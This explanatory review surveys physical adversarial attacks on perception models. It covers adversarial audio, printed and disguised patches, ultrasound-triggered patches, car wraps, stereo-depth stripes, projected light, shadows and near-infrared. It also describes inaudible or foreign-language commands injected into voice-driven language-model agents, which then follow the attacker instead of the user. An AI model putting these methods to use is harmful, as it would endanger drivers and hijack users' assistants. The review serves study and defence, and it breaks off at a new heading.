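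Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, played their attacks on a noisy street in Hollywood and inside a car. They targeted systems that recognise everyday sounds, such as gunshots or barking, rather than speech. Many such systems build on CLAP, a family of public models that match sounds with written descriptions. The team computed the attacks using only public CLAP models, then tried them on other systems.

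The new attack generates recordings from scratch instead of altering an existing one. For example, it generates ten recordings of a cat's meow, steering each towards a sound that CLAP would classify as a gunshot. During this search, two independent audio models, not human listeners, judge whether each recording still passes for a meow. The attack discards those that don't and keeps the most effective of the rest. Listeners have no original to compare the result with. The method suits an attacker who can use any meow, but not one who has to alter a particular song or speech.

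The hardest test combined playback in a room with transfer to a different model. The team recorded the playback on an iPhone and gave the recording to Audio Flamingo 2, whose audio model shares no parameters with those used in the search. The generated sounds produced the attacker's chosen class 18% to 19% of the time, compared with 1.25% to 11.8% for small perturbations of existing recordings.

These rates are modest, and one of the two sets of test sounds has only ten classes, so a system that misclassified a sound would sometimes pick the attacker's class by chance. Audio Flamingo 2 also classified only 40% to 49% of the unaltered files correctly. Playback through the air explains only part of the gap between the two attacks. When supplied as files, the generated sounds were already more than twice as successful against this system as the small perturbations. Small perturbations with a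 looser size limit also still worked well after playback against the public models used in the search. Torp and colleagues therefore provide better evidence that natural-sounding attacks carry over to unfamiliar models than that faint perturbations cannot survive playback in a street.

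## Why are printed attacks so visible, and can they be disguised?

Most printed attacks that work are easy to notice, like the audio attacks that worked reliably in real rooms. Attackers who wanted their prints to work when seen through a camera largely gave up on faint changes to the whole picture and turned to adversarial patches, which cover one part of a scene with a strong pattern. A patch can change each pixel by any amount but is limited in how many pixels it covers. People can see the patch, so attackers can disguise it only by making it look ordinary.

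### From every pixel to one small area

Na, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, tested patches on the kind of software that runs automated checkouts. They write a patched picture as

x_adv = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p,

where x is the original picture, p is the pattern, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask m is 1 inside the patch and 0 everywhere else. Outside the mask the picture stays exactly as it was, and inside it the pattern replaces the picture completely, so a pixel can go from black to white.

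A patch suits physical attacks partly because an attacker can reach only part of a scene. They can put a sticker on a road sign but can't add a faint pattern to the sky behind it. The research organisation RAND similarly calls small changes to every pixel impractical in military use, because an adversary is unlikely to be able to inject noise directly into a remote sensor.

Strong colours also withstand printing better. If two neighbouring areas of a patch differ by 200 steps out of 255, that difference is nearly nine times the average error that Sharif and colleagues measured from printing and scanning. If each area is ten camera pixels wide, a slight blur only softens its edges.

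Concentrating the change in one place does not reduce the total change needed, at least in a linear model. In the 1,000-pixel example with a blurring camera, each pixel effectively had a weight of 0.05 and the score had to rise by 6, so the changes had to add up to 120. The attacker could raise all 1,000 pixels by 0.12, or use a patch covering about a quarter of the picture to turn 240 mid-grey pixels white, changing each by 0.5.

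Patches that fool real networks are often much smaller. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) suggest in *Adversarial Patch* that this is because of how image classifiers are trained. A photograph may contain several objects, but the classifier is given only one correct label per image, so it has to learn to pick out whatever is most salient. A patch can be far more salient to the network than any real object.

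If this is right, a patch should have a more limited effect on an object detector, because a detector labels each object separately. Brown and colleagues expected that a patch designed to be classified as a toaster would make a detector report a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the scene. Na and colleagues cite later work in which patches made for classifiers were ineffective against detectors.

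### Eyeglasses, stickers and a toaster

Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames of 2016, which covered about 6.5% of the face image, were an early step towards patches. The researchers printed the patterns on paper, fixed them to real frames, and wore them in front of a camera indoors. Frames designed to stop a network from recognising the wearer worked in at least 80% of the images of each person. Frames designed to make it recognise the wearer as somebody else had success rates from about 16% to 100%, depending on the network, the wearer and the target. One network identified a male researcher as the actress Milla Jovovich in about 88% of the images.

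Glasses are a sensible place for a pattern because people expect to see them on a face, though these looked garish. But Brown and colleagues point out that each pair was made for the attacker's own face and designed for a fixed orientation.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) confined a perturbation to the surface of a stop sign. They optimised it over photographs of a real sign from various distances and angles, and over simulated distortions. When they put a few black and white stickers on the sign, the classifier they targeted classified it as a speed limit sign in every photograph from fixed positions and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car.

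In another version, the stickers formed words, like graffiti. This version worked in only 10 of 15 photographs. That is weak evidence that disguise makes an attack less effective, because the difference between versions was only five photographs and the layouts differed in more than whether they formed words. As described earlier, Lu and colleagues found that two object detectors recognised signs from this project about as well as real ones.

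The glasses and the stickers each suited one object. Brown and colleagues wanted a patch that would work in any scene, so they looked for the pattern p that maximises

E[ log P(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ].

Here ŷ is the label the attacker wants. The function A applies a transformation t to the patch, such as rotating or resizing it, and pastes it into picture x at location l. E is the average over random pictures, locations and transformations. This is expectation over transformation with the background varied as well. The attacker doesn't need to know what else will be in the picture, and other people can print and use the same patch.

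The researchers optimised one patch against five image classifiers at once and tested each patch size on 400 pictures. In a black-box version, they optimised the patch on four classifiers and tested it on the fifth. These attacks needed much larger patches than attacks designed for a single image and position, but they were far more effective than a photograph of a toaster, the target object, pasted into the same pictures. The patches therefore do not work simply by showing the network a picture of the target.

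Brown and colleagues printed the patch and put it on a table beside a banana. The classifier VGG16 had labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence, but once the patch was added it changed the label to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They reported this for only one scene, so it doesn't establish a success rate. The patch also had some effect on a phone app that ran an unfamiliar model, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. They had not optimised the colours for printing, which they think may explain the weaker result. They also advise keeping the printed patch within 20 degrees of upright.

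Brown and colleagues then tried to make the patch less noticeable to people by giving it the outline of a peace sign and penalising differences from a tie-dye pattern. In digital tests, the disguised patches kept much of their ability to fool the classifiers. They argue that people who notice such a patch may take it for art, and that many systems run without anyone checking each input.

### What does a natural appearance cost?

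Disguising an attack limits the patterns it can use. With a perfect search, this limit could never strengthen the attack under the conditions it was optimised for, because an unrestricted search also covers every disguised pattern. But real searches are imperfect and real conditions differ from simulated ones, so a restriction can do little harm or even help, as a mild smoothness penalty did in Woo and Lee's tests on patches for vehicles.

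How freely an attacker can disguise a patch may depend on what the model is meant to output. Na and colleagues generated patches to make a detector mistake one snack for another. For each of 21 target products, they ran searches starting from a grey square, random colours, and colours based on the product's average. All the patches ended up with colours and shapes similar to those of their targets. Starting from the product's colours took 86 rounds, compared with about 140 from the grey square, but did not raise the average success rate, which stayed around 25%. If a patch that imitates a particular object tends to end up resembling it, the attacker isn't free to make the patch look like something else. An attacker who only wants to hide an object may have more freedom.

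Hu, Kung and colleagues (2021) used that freedom in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*. They started with an image generator, a network that turns a short list of numbers into a realistic picture, such as a dog. If G is the generator and z the list, the patch is

p = G(z).

The attacker adjusts z until the patch stops a detector from finding the person wearing it, but keeps z within the range that produces typical pictures. The generator's training makes the patch look natural, so the search needs no separate penalty for unnatural pictures. However, the attacker can adjust only the few hundred numbers in z, rather than the nearly 200,000 values in a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels.

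In digital tests, the natural-looking patches greatly reduced the accuracy of the detector YOLOv2, though less than an earlier undisguised patch did. Hu and colleagues also printed their patches on clothing and showed that they worked on camera. A large picture of a dog on a shirt is easy to see, but few people would find it suspicious.

Clothing is a difficult surface for any patch because it folds and moves with the wearer. The company Two Six Technologies describes two failed wearable attacks, one using duct tape and the other cardboard squares. The simulation did not include how objects wrap, bend and cast shadows on a person, and the cardboard squares did not stay facing the camera.

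*Ethical Testing in the Real World* (2020) has a point about overclaiming when it criticises researchers who tried printed patches for hiding people and then suggested that security systems might be vulnerable. Someone who relies on such a patch for protection could be in danger if it fails. In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*, the security expert Schneier (2026) makes a similar complaint about commercial products and adds that even a successful test does not cover the next version of the software. Bill Swearingen, whose noRecognition project designs patterns to defeat surveillance software, told Fast Company Middle East that a pattern that beats one model often won't beat several others.

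### Patterns along the edge of a sign

A picture that looks natural by itself can still look out of place. In *Perceptual-Sensitive GAN for Generating Adversarial Patches*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a generator to produce patches that resemble the graffiti on real signs. *The Outline of Deception* argues that such patches don't match the sign behind them and tend to cover the number or symbol, which is where drivers look. An attacker also has to leave the patch in place, perhaps for weeks, which gives many people a chance to notice it.

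Its own method puts the pattern in a narrow band along the sign's edge. Software finds the sign's outline, then a generator fills the band with a pattern based on the colours and textures around it. The search penalises colours that are too vivid or too different from the background, and textures that don't match. The texture penalties start weak and grow during the search, because strong ones at the beginning would make it hard to find any pattern that fools the classifier.

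These penalties still allow a visible difference. The limit on the colour difference is 12 units in LAB colour space, but the paper describes differences of 10 or more as clearly noticeable. The search also compares the band's average colour with that of its surroundings, so light and dark areas can partly offset each other in this penalty.

In digital tests on 265 traffic signs, the attack's best success rates against four classifiers were between 80% and 92%. It did better than an undisguised square patch made with Brown and colleagues' method, but the result is less striking because the band probably covered more of the picture. The square covered 3.5% (24 by 24 pixels in a picture of 128 by 128), while the band covered less than 10% on average. Making the band wider improved the attack but hid more of the sign.

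The area may also explain why the undisguised square scored better for stealth than the edge pattern. On a standard measure of structural similarity, where 1 means identical, the square scored 0.959 and the edge pattern 0.929. A small, garish square can score well because it leaves most of the picture unchanged, yet people may notice it first. A study with human observers is planned, but the paper's claims about stealth are based on computed scores.

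For the physical test, the team printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them in daylight with a phone, from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and at angles of up to 15 degrees to either side. The printed images came from the attack on one classifier and were those that transferred best to other models.

| Classifier | Success rate on photographed prints |
|---|---|
| GTSRB-CNN (used to design the patterns) | 78.3% |
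| ResNet50 | 51.7% |
| ResNet18 | 46.7% |
| MobileNet | 43.3% |

All four classifiers correctly labeled photographs of the same signs without the patterns, so the patterns caused the errors, not the printing. The attack succeeded less often as distance increased, but the angle made little difference. The team cropped each photograph before classifying it, so the attack wasn't tested with the imprecise framing a detector would produce. They also counted any wrong label as a success. The results suggest that a subtle-looking attack can work on small prints at close range, but they don't show how well the band would work on a full-sized sign seen from a moving car.

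### A patch with a switch

A conspicuous patch can be discovered because it affects every car that passes. A company testing a car on that road will find that its software makes the same mistake each time it reaches a certain poster. *TPatch* (Zhu, Ji and colleagues, 2023) presents a patch that fools a camera's software only when the attacker sends a signal, so most cars drive past it without error.

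The signal is ultrasound aimed at the car's camera. Many cameras use motion sensors to help steady the picture. Sound at a suitable frequency can disturb these sensors, so the camera corrects for movement that never happened and blurs the image in a particular direction. Zhu and colleagues measured the blur they could produce and designed the patch to work only when that blur is present.

Their search minimises

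E[ L_pos + λ·L_neg ] + α·TV + β·L_content.

L_pos is small when the patch fools the model in a blurred picture, and L_neg is small when the patch has no effect without the blur. Minimising both makes the attack depend on blur, whereas most attackers try to make a pattern work in spite of it. E averages over random pictures, positions and distortions, as in ordinary expectation over transformation. TV penalises rough patterns, and L_content penalises differences from an innocent picture chosen by the attacker. The weights λ, α and β set the balance between the terms.

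To disguise the patch as an innocent picture, Zhu and colleagues ran both through a network trained to recognise objects and compared its internal responses, which depend more on shapes and their arrangement than on exact colours. They had first considered comparing the two images pixel by pixel, but this tended to wash out the picture's outlines. With the network comparison, the patch kept the recognisable form of a cartoon character, for example, while its colours and details could change to make the attack work.

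In simulation, the patch hid an object from three detectors 88.4% of the time on average and made them report an object that wasn't there 91.9% of the time. It made eight image classifiers output a chosen label 85.7% of the time. An attempt counted as a success only if the patch worked with the blur and did nothing without it. Success rates varied widely between targets. The classifier Inception v3 output "traffic light" more than 99% of the time when that was the chosen label, but "trolleybus" only 0.04% of the time.

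In these simulations, blur typical of ordinary driving at 40 to 60 kilometres an hour never triggered the patch, and blur equivalent to 200 to 300 kilometres an hour triggered it 5.2% of the time. The attack carried over between two versions of the YOLO detector 86% of the time on average, but only 49% of the time between YOLO and Faster R-CNN, which is built differently.

Zhu and colleagues then printed their patches and drove a small autonomous vehicle towards them on closed roads, using a phone mounted on the front as its camera. The vehicle started about 15 metres away and stopped within 1 to 2 metres. In the best 150 consecutive frames of each drive, the patches hid a stop sign in 100% of frames and created a false one in 86.4%. Those frames cover about five seconds at 30 frames a second, which is long enough to matter to a car, but they exclude the stretches where the attack did worse.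 The rates also reflect the trigger and the disguise together, so they do not show how much the cartoon lowers success.

The switch mainly hides the patch from companies that test for dangerous patterns. People on the road still see a board 60 centimetres wide, and whether they take it for an ordinary picture depends on the cartoon and on where the board stands. The attacker also needs equipment near the target car, since the longest range that worked was about 6 metres.

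### Covering a whole vehicle

A flat patch is most effective from the front. It looks narrow from the side and can't be seen from behind the object, so some researchers cover the entire vehicle. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, optimised a surface pattern for a car in a driving simulator, with cameras all around it, 5 to 40 metres away.

Liu and colleagues wanted the pattern to work on detectors that the attacker had no access to. Patterns optimised against a single detector did badly against detectors with a very different design, so the team used four diverse detectors in the search. The gradients of different detectors often conflict, as do those of different viewpoints. The team adjusted the conflicting gradients separately in small areas of the surface to stop them cancelling out.

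They then covered a 1:18 scale model car with printed film and photographed it from various angles and distances.

| Detectors | Success rate in the simulator | Success rate on the model car |
|---|---|---|
| The four used in the search | 76.81% | 65.71% |
| Convolutional networks | 82.08% | 72.76% |
| Vision transformers | 79.99% | 70.63% |

Convolutional networks analyse a picture through small local filters, while vision transformers compare parts of the picture with one another. The attack was 9 to 11 percentage points less successful in each group outside the simulator. Surprisingly, it was least successful against the four detectors used in the search. This is probably because the team chose them for their diversity and included ConvNeXt, which had been hard to fool with patterns designed for a single other detector.

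The success rates, which look high for a black-box attack, include every attempt that lowered the detector's confidence that it had found the car to below 50%. A system with a lower threshold might still have detected the car. The rates also don't measure how the car looks to people.

A smoother pattern helped here, as it did in Woo and Lee's experiments. Without the smoothness penalty, the simulated success rates fell by about 13 to 14 percentage points. But broad areas of colour are easier to see on a whole car.

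A real car has windows, wheels and lights that film cannot easily cover. In August 2026, Swearingen said that one of his patterns had worked on a Toyota Yaris driven past a Flock number-plate camera, according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026). But Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reported that, in the test video, the camera still detected the car with its body wrapped and missed it only once the pattern covered the windows too. It added that people could easily have picked the car out of a crowd.

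### Ordinary stripes and false distances

Some patterns can mislead a machine without looking strange. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) described work by Sara Rampazzi's team on repeated patterns such as stripes, which can make a vehicle or robot misjudge how far away an obstacle is. Fences and other regularly spaced objects can cause the same error by accident.

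The problem affects stereo cameras, which estimate distance from two pictures taken side by side. Hold up a finger and close each eye in turn, and the finger jumps sideways by more than the wall behind it. Software measures this jump for each point and calculates

Z = f·B / d,

where Z is the distance to the point, B the gap between the cameras, f the focal length in pixels, and d the jump in pixels.

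To find d, the software has to decide which point in the right-hand picture matches a given point in the left-hand one. *DepthVanish* (2025) expresses this as choosing the d with the lowest matching cost C(x, d). If a pattern repeats every s pixels, then

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s) for any whole number n,

so several values of d look equally good.

Suppose two cameras are 12 centimetres apart, their focal length is 1,000 pixels, and a fence stands 6 metres away. The fence should shift by 20 pixels between the two images. If its posts appear every 5 pixels, shifts of 15 and 25 pixels match almost as well, which would put the fence at 8 metres or 4.8 metres. The software may therefore place it 2 metres too far away or 1.2 metres too near. The pattern doesn't have to be finely tuned to a network's weights, and people see only a fence.

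Rampazzi's team found the weakness in several sensors, in conventional matching algorithms and in AI models. In one driving test, they projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The following vehicle's software underestimated the distance to part of the vehicle ahead by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

The Florida team also reports that a small pattern in the right place can be enough. In *DepthVanish*, however, simply repeating a pattern inside a small patch gave an estimated distance of 7.1 metres, close to the true 7 metres. The paper concludes that plain repetition in a small area creates too little ambiguity and that an effective patch needs a more elaborate structure. Both findings could be true if the Florida team chose its patterns and positions more carefully or tested more vulnerable systems, but the university's announcement gives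 no error sizes or success rates to compare with the *DepthVanish* result.

An attacker who needs an elaborate pattern may not be able to make it look as ordinary as stripes. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes an optimised texture that covers an object and makes its estimated depth blend into the background, and reports success in simulation and with real stereo cameras. It calls the attack stealthy, but this seems to mean that the object is hidden from the depth software, since the texture remains in plain view.

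## Can projected light, infrared or ultrasound avoid the trade-off?

When an attacker strengthens a printed patch or an altered song to fool a model, people nearby are also more likely to notice it. Some researchers have tried to reduce this trade-off by showing a visible pattern for only a few seconds. Others have used light or sound that a sensor records but people cannot perceive.

For light, a simple model shows what they hope to gain. Let L(λ) be the light that the attack adds at wavelength λ. Then, roughly,

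change in the camera's picture = Σ L(λ)·C(λ),

change that a person sees = Σ L(λ)·H(λ),

where C(λ) and H(λ) are the sensitivities of the camera and the human eye. Both are high for visible light, so the two changes grow together. At a wavelength where H is close to zero and C is not, the attacker can turn up the light without anybody seeing a difference. The limit ε, which stands in for human perception in many attacks, would no longer matter.

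### Visible patterns that last a few seconds

In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) projected coloured patterns onto a real stop sign so that a car's software would miss it. An attacker can switch the projector on for one car and then off again, so anyone who inspects the sign later will find nothing wrong with it.

The team measured how projected colours looked on the sign and built the results into the simulated channel. White parts of the sign could take on bluish tones, while red parts mostly turned other shades of red. An attacker using a projector therefore has far fewer colours available than one using a printer.

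Surrounding light restricts the choice further. The projector put about 800 lux of white light on the sign. In a room at 120 lux, it could therefore make a spot on a white surface at most 7.7 times as bright as the rest of the surface. That ratio falls to 2.3 at 600 lux, and would be 1.04 on a sunny day, which Lovisotto and colleagues put at about 18,000 lux.

The table shows how often four networks missed the sign indoors, at distances of up to 12 metres and angles of up to 30 degrees. YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN are object detectors, and the other two classify cropped pictures of signs. In each case the attacker had white-box access and computed a new pattern for each light level.

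| Surrounding light | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100.0% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

The paper gives somewhat higher rates elsewhere for the two sign classifiers at 600 lux (12.8% and 69.1%), but the trend is the same. LISA-CNN missed a few unaltered signs, so its rates slightly overstate the attack's success.

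At 600 lux the projector still cast more light on the sign than the room lighting did, yet three of the four networks recognised the sign in most frames. The attack therefore needs a projection that dominates the sign's appearance. The final loss for YOLOv3 also rose from 0.09 at 120 lux to 1.80 at 600 lux, so even in simulation the search could no longer find a reliable pattern in the available colours.

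Mask R-CNN was the hardest to fool. Lovisotto and colleagues found that it sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, which a projector cannot change. How well an attack transferred between models depended on the ambient light. Patterns computed against Mask R-CNN hid the sign from YOLOv3 in 98.7% of frames at 120 lux and in 32.0% at 300 lux.

The team then drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 kilometres an hour, shortly before sunset, with the surrounding light again at about 120 lux. They reused the patterns from the indoor tests. The two classifiers missed the sign in every frame, and the two detectors missed it more than 77% of the time. The car covered the tested stretch, from 18 metres away to about 7, in roughly three or four seconds, so an attacker would not have to project the pattern for long.

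In these tests the projector stood 2 metres from the sign. Because light spreads out, doubling the distance with the same lens leaves a quarter as much light on each part of the sign. Lovisotto and colleagues calculated that a projector costing about $3,200 could deliver 800 lux from 7.5 metres away, and one costing about $44,000 could do so from 13 metres, but they did not test either range. An attacker with a projector can avoid touching the sign, but needs dim light, a clear line of sight and bulky equipment nearby, and people can see the pattern while it is on.

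### Can a projection be faint?

Short duration would matter less if the pattern were hard to see in the first place. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, ask whether that is possible and answer no. They describe the colour g that a camera records at one spot as

g = V·M(f) + b.

Here f is the colour the computer sends to the projector, and M is the projector's response to it. V describes how the surface reflects and mixes red, green and blue light, and b is the surrounding light's contribution. The attacker controls only f. If the surface reflects little of a colour, or already looks as bright as the camera can record, changing f hardly changes g.

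A projector cannot darken an object, so in one attack the projector lit the whole object evenly and formed the pattern by raising and lowering that light. This gives the attacker darker areas as well as brighter ones, but anyone present can see that something is lighting the object.

They tried 16 targeted attacks on each of four objects. All 16 worked on a cardigan, 8 on a basketball, 4 on a mug and 3 on a teddy bear, or 31 out of 64 in total. The choice of classifier made much less difference (17 successes out of 32 for one and 14 for the other). Projected light works well on rough fabric but not on shiny or strongly coloured surfaces. An attacker cannot fix this with a better search, and often can't choose the surface.

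The amount of light needed also depends on the target label. Gnanasambandam and colleagues used a fairly weak pattern to make a classifier mistake a book for a comic book, but they needed a stronger one for "pretzel", and both patterns were visible.

Huang and Ling (2020) were more optimistic in *SPAA*. They trained a neural network to predict how a projected image would look in a particular scene, then used it to search for faint patterns that still worked. They tested 13 scenes with ten target labels each, and varied how large a change the search had to make. The table compares their faintest and strongest settings. Colour difference is a standard estimate of how different two colours look to people, here averaged over the picture.

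| Classifier | Success, faintest | Colour difference | Success, strongest | Colour difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 41.5% | 2.6 | 76.9% | 4.4 |
| ResNet-18 | 73.1% | 2.7 | 97.7% | 4.8 |
| VGG-16 | 69.2% | 2.8 | 94.6% | 4.8 |

Success and visibility rose together for all three classifiers, but a better model of the channel achieved more success for a similar colour change. An older approach, which designed a digital attack first and then worked out how to project it, succeeded 20% to 41% of the time, roughly half as often as the newer method's faintest setting, with about the same colour difference. By another measure, structural similarity, the older method's pictures were slightly closer to the originals. When any wrong answer counted as success, even the faintest setting worked at least 85% of the time.

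These numbers overstate the attack's stealth because both pictures in each comparison included plain grey light from the projector. The colour difference therefore measures how visible the pattern is but excludes the projector's own glow. The network also had to learn each scene separately, and Huang and Ling acknowledge that the attack is sensitive to surrounding light. A faint projection may be feasible on a still object in a room that the attacker has already measured, but conditions on a street are very different.

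### Shadows

A shadow darkens a surface instead of adding light as a projector does, and it looks ordinary to people. *Shadows can be Dangerous* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) searched for shadows that would make a classifier misread a traffic sign. The search was black-box and used only the model's confidence in each answer. It adjusted the three corners of a triangular shadow, so the attack contains no fine detail for distance or blur to remove.

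The shadow attack works better when the shadow is darker. Let k be the lightness of the surface inside the shadow divided by its lightness outside. In a collection of real photographs, k averaged 0.43. At that value, simulated shadows fooled a classifier of American signs 98.2% of the time and a classifier of German signs 90.5% of the time. With a very dark shadow (k = 0.2), the rates were 100% and 97.4%, and with a weak one (k = 0.7), they fell to 72.7% and 66.7%.

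Zhong and colleagues preferred triangular shadows because complicated ones look unnatural, but this choice made the attack slightly less successful. On German signs, shadows with three corners succeeded 90.8% of the time, compared with 97.6% when nine corners were allowed.

Outdoors, they cast a shadow on a 25 mph speed limit sign and moved a camera towards it. The classifier misclassified all 220 frames, 96% of them as 35 mph. Indoors, with a torch in place of the sun, it misclassified between 95% and 100% of frames for each of four speed limit signs. These rates are high, but speed limit signs differ only in their digits, which a shadow can partly obscure. They also marked the sign by hand in each outdoor frame before classifying it, so the attack wasn't tested with the imprecise framing of a real detector.

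The attacker needs a single strong light source, since a second one fills in the shadow, and cannot choose which wrong answer the model gives. The attack is also brief because the sun moves. In simulations of a shadow timed for 8:30 in the morning, it worked for anything from dozens of seconds to several minutes. Zhong and colleagues present this as an advantage because the shadow is harmless for the rest of the day, but a cloud passing during that short period would end the attack. They base their claim of stealth on how common shadows are, not on tests with observers.

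### Light that only the camera records

People cannot see near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum, but the silicon sensors in cameras respond to it. Many cameras therefore have a filter that blocks it. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) reports that car makers often leave the filter out because it costs money and makes the camera worse in dim light.

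Zimmer and colleagues projected infrared patterns onto traffic signs. The signs look unchanged to people, but the camera records patches of altered colour, mainly because infrared adds to the red channel. The attack aimed for specific wrong answers, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit, whereas earlier infrared attacks on signs generally couldn't control which wrong answer the model gave. The researchers searched for patterns using expectation over transformation, with black-box access to the classifier's confidence scores.

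The main physical tests took place at about 1,000 lux, in a brightly lit basement and then in a car park, with the infrared source 2 metres from the sign. The team made ten patterns for each goal, and all of them worked indoors. Outdoors, nine out of ten made the classifier output a lower speed limit, eight out of ten a higher one, and all ten made it classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Seven out of ten made it classify a yield sign as a priority road sign.

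When the camera was in a car approaching the sign from 30 metres away at 10 or 30 kilometres an hour, the attacks worked in 80% to 99% of frames, depending on the goal. With a stationary camera 4 to 9 metres away, the average success rate stayed above 90% at almost every position. It dropped at one steep angle and at some positions where the infrared source's reflection on the sign became too prominent. One set of patterns worked nine times out of ten on a second camera.

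A perturbation that people cannot see can still work on a real road with a moving camera. Zimmer and colleagues reached these rates in brighter surroundings than any in which Lovisotto and colleagues tested their projector. An attacker can turn up an infrared source without changing how the sign looks to people, so the need for stealth no longer limits the source's power.

Surrounding light still limits the attack, because the source has a fixed strength and sunlight competes with it in the camera. In physical tests, the team could produce clear patterns at up to about 1,100 lux, or 300 lux with a weaker source. They used simulation to study brighter conditions. For German signs, success mostly stayed above 90% below 2,000 lux, although turning a stop sign into a speed limit worked only about 70% of the time. Success rates fell as the light increased further. Since 2,000 lux is a ninth of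 the sunny-day figure above, the attack suits dusk, heavy cloud or indoor car parks better than midday.

The attack on stop signs had a perfect success rate outdoors, which is odd because its goal was the hardest to achieve in simulation. This shows how much a test with ten patterns and a single choice of target can miss.

The attack requires a camera without an infrared-blocking filter. With a filter, C(λ) is close to zero in the infrared too, so the pattern is invisible to the camera as well as to people. The attacker also has to aim a device at the sign from close by. Although the pattern is invisible to the naked eye, anybody who watches the camera's footage will see blotches on the sign.

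Attacks can also use timing to affect a camera without people noticing. Many cameras record a picture row by row, so a lamp that flickers fast enough brightens some rows and not others, while people see a steady light. Zhong and colleagues cite an attack of this kind. Its pattern depends on how the camera reads out its rows, so the attacker is again tied to the victim's particular equipment.

### How a microphone turns ultrasound into speech

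Ultrasound is too high-pitched for people to hear, and a perfect microphone followed by an ordinary filter would leave no trace of it in the recording. Real microphones distort slightly. If s is the sound that arrives, the output is approximately

a₁·s + a₂·s²,

where a₂ is small. Suppose s consists of two ultrasonic tones with frequencies f₁ and f₂. Squaring their sum multiplies the tones together, and

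2·cos(2πf₁t)·cos(2πf₂t) = cos(2π(f₁ − f₂)t) + cos(2π(f₁ + f₂)t).

If two ultrasonic tones are 1,000 Hz apart, the microphone's output contains a 1,000 Hz tone that nobody in the room heard. Speech is a mixture of many tones, so ultrasound can carry a whole spoken command this way. DolphinAttack, published in 2017, used this effect to give voice assistants commands that people could not hear.

The attack exploits the microphone more than the recognition model. The model receives something close to ordinary speech, so the attack avoids the fragility of most adversarial audio.

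Using ultrasound to hide a command shortens its range. The recovered command depends on the square of the ultrasound's amplitude, so each doubling of the distance in open air weakens the command by 12 dB, compared with 6 dB for an audible voice. Air also absorbs ultrasound faster than speech.

Recent tests are consistent with this. In *Piggybacking on Perception*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied voice-driven agents, which are language-model assistants that can carry out tasks such as sending messages. They played hidden commands while the user was speaking. Some commands were inaudible, some sounded like noise, and others were audible but hard to follow because they were very fast, in a dialect or in a foreign language.

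In a benchmark covering 11 models, commands based on DolphinAttack had the highest average success rate of the ten methods, at 81.6%. Commands in a foreign language reached 72.4%. Another language model helped judge whether each agent had followed the hidden command, and the agents ran in a test environment where their actions had no real effects.

In physical tests, the inaudible attacks weakened more with distance than the audible but confusing ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the inaudible attacks' greater dependence on signal strength and on the microphone. The foreign-language attack was tested on three more models at four distances from 2 to 5 metres. It succeeded in 10 of the 12 combinations, failing once at 3 metres and once at 5. With so few trials, this shows only that the attack can work at such distances.

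Success also depends on the direction of the source. At half a metre, the average across all ten methods, including audible ones, fell from 69% when the source faced the device to 28% when it was at a right angle. The drop is probably largest for the inaudible attacks, because high-frequency sound travels in a narrower beam.

Liu and colleagues also tested the attacks on 20 volunteers who were using a commercial AI smartphone and did not know when an attack would come. The volunteers rarely noticed the inaudible commands, and the phone carried out about 60% of those commands. They often noticed the noise-like commands, and when commands were in dialects or foreign languages, they tended to hear a voice without understanding it. All the volunteers came from the team's own laboratory, were between 20 and 40, and had passed a hearing test, so the result is weak evidence about children, who can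 often hear higher frequencies than adults.

An attacker can strengthen a near-infrared or ultrasound signal without making it more noticeable, which is impossible with printed attacks or ordinary loudspeakers. Ultrasound attacks, however, require special equipment close to the device, pointed at a microphone that distorts the signal in the right way.

Users may notice even a silent command, because it can stop the agent from doing what they asked. The 11 agents carried out the user's own request 76% of the time on average without an attack, but only 11.6% of the time during the DolphinAttack-style attacks. A user who asks about the weather and gets no answer may well check the phone, despite having heard nothing suspicious.

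## Must stealth and survival conflict, and how can the trade-off be measured?

Most attacks became easier to notice when they had to survive a loudspeaker, printer or projector, but a few became harder to notice. A short argument shows that the need to survive can never make the best possible perturbation less noticeable, but it doesn't show how much more noticeable the perturbation has to be. Real searches also rarely find the best one.

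### The subset argument

Let A be the set of all perturbations that fool the model when nothing distorts them. Let B be the set of those that fool it undistorted and also after every channel in some range T. Every member of B is also a member of A. If v(δ) measures how noticeable a perturbation is, then

min v(δ) over A ≤ min v(δ) over B.

In the same way, a city's cheapest flat with a balcony can't cost less than its cheapest flat. The argument doesn't depend on how neural networks, hearing or ink work, and it holds for any measure v, including the share of people who notice the change. Adding channels to T can only remove members from B, so the minimum for B stays the same or rises.

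The argument requires the perturbation to work without distortion as well as through the channels. Expectation over transformation doesn't guarantee that it will work without distortion, because the method optimises an average. A perturbation that works in 90% of simulated rooms may fail on the clean file.

### What the argument leaves open

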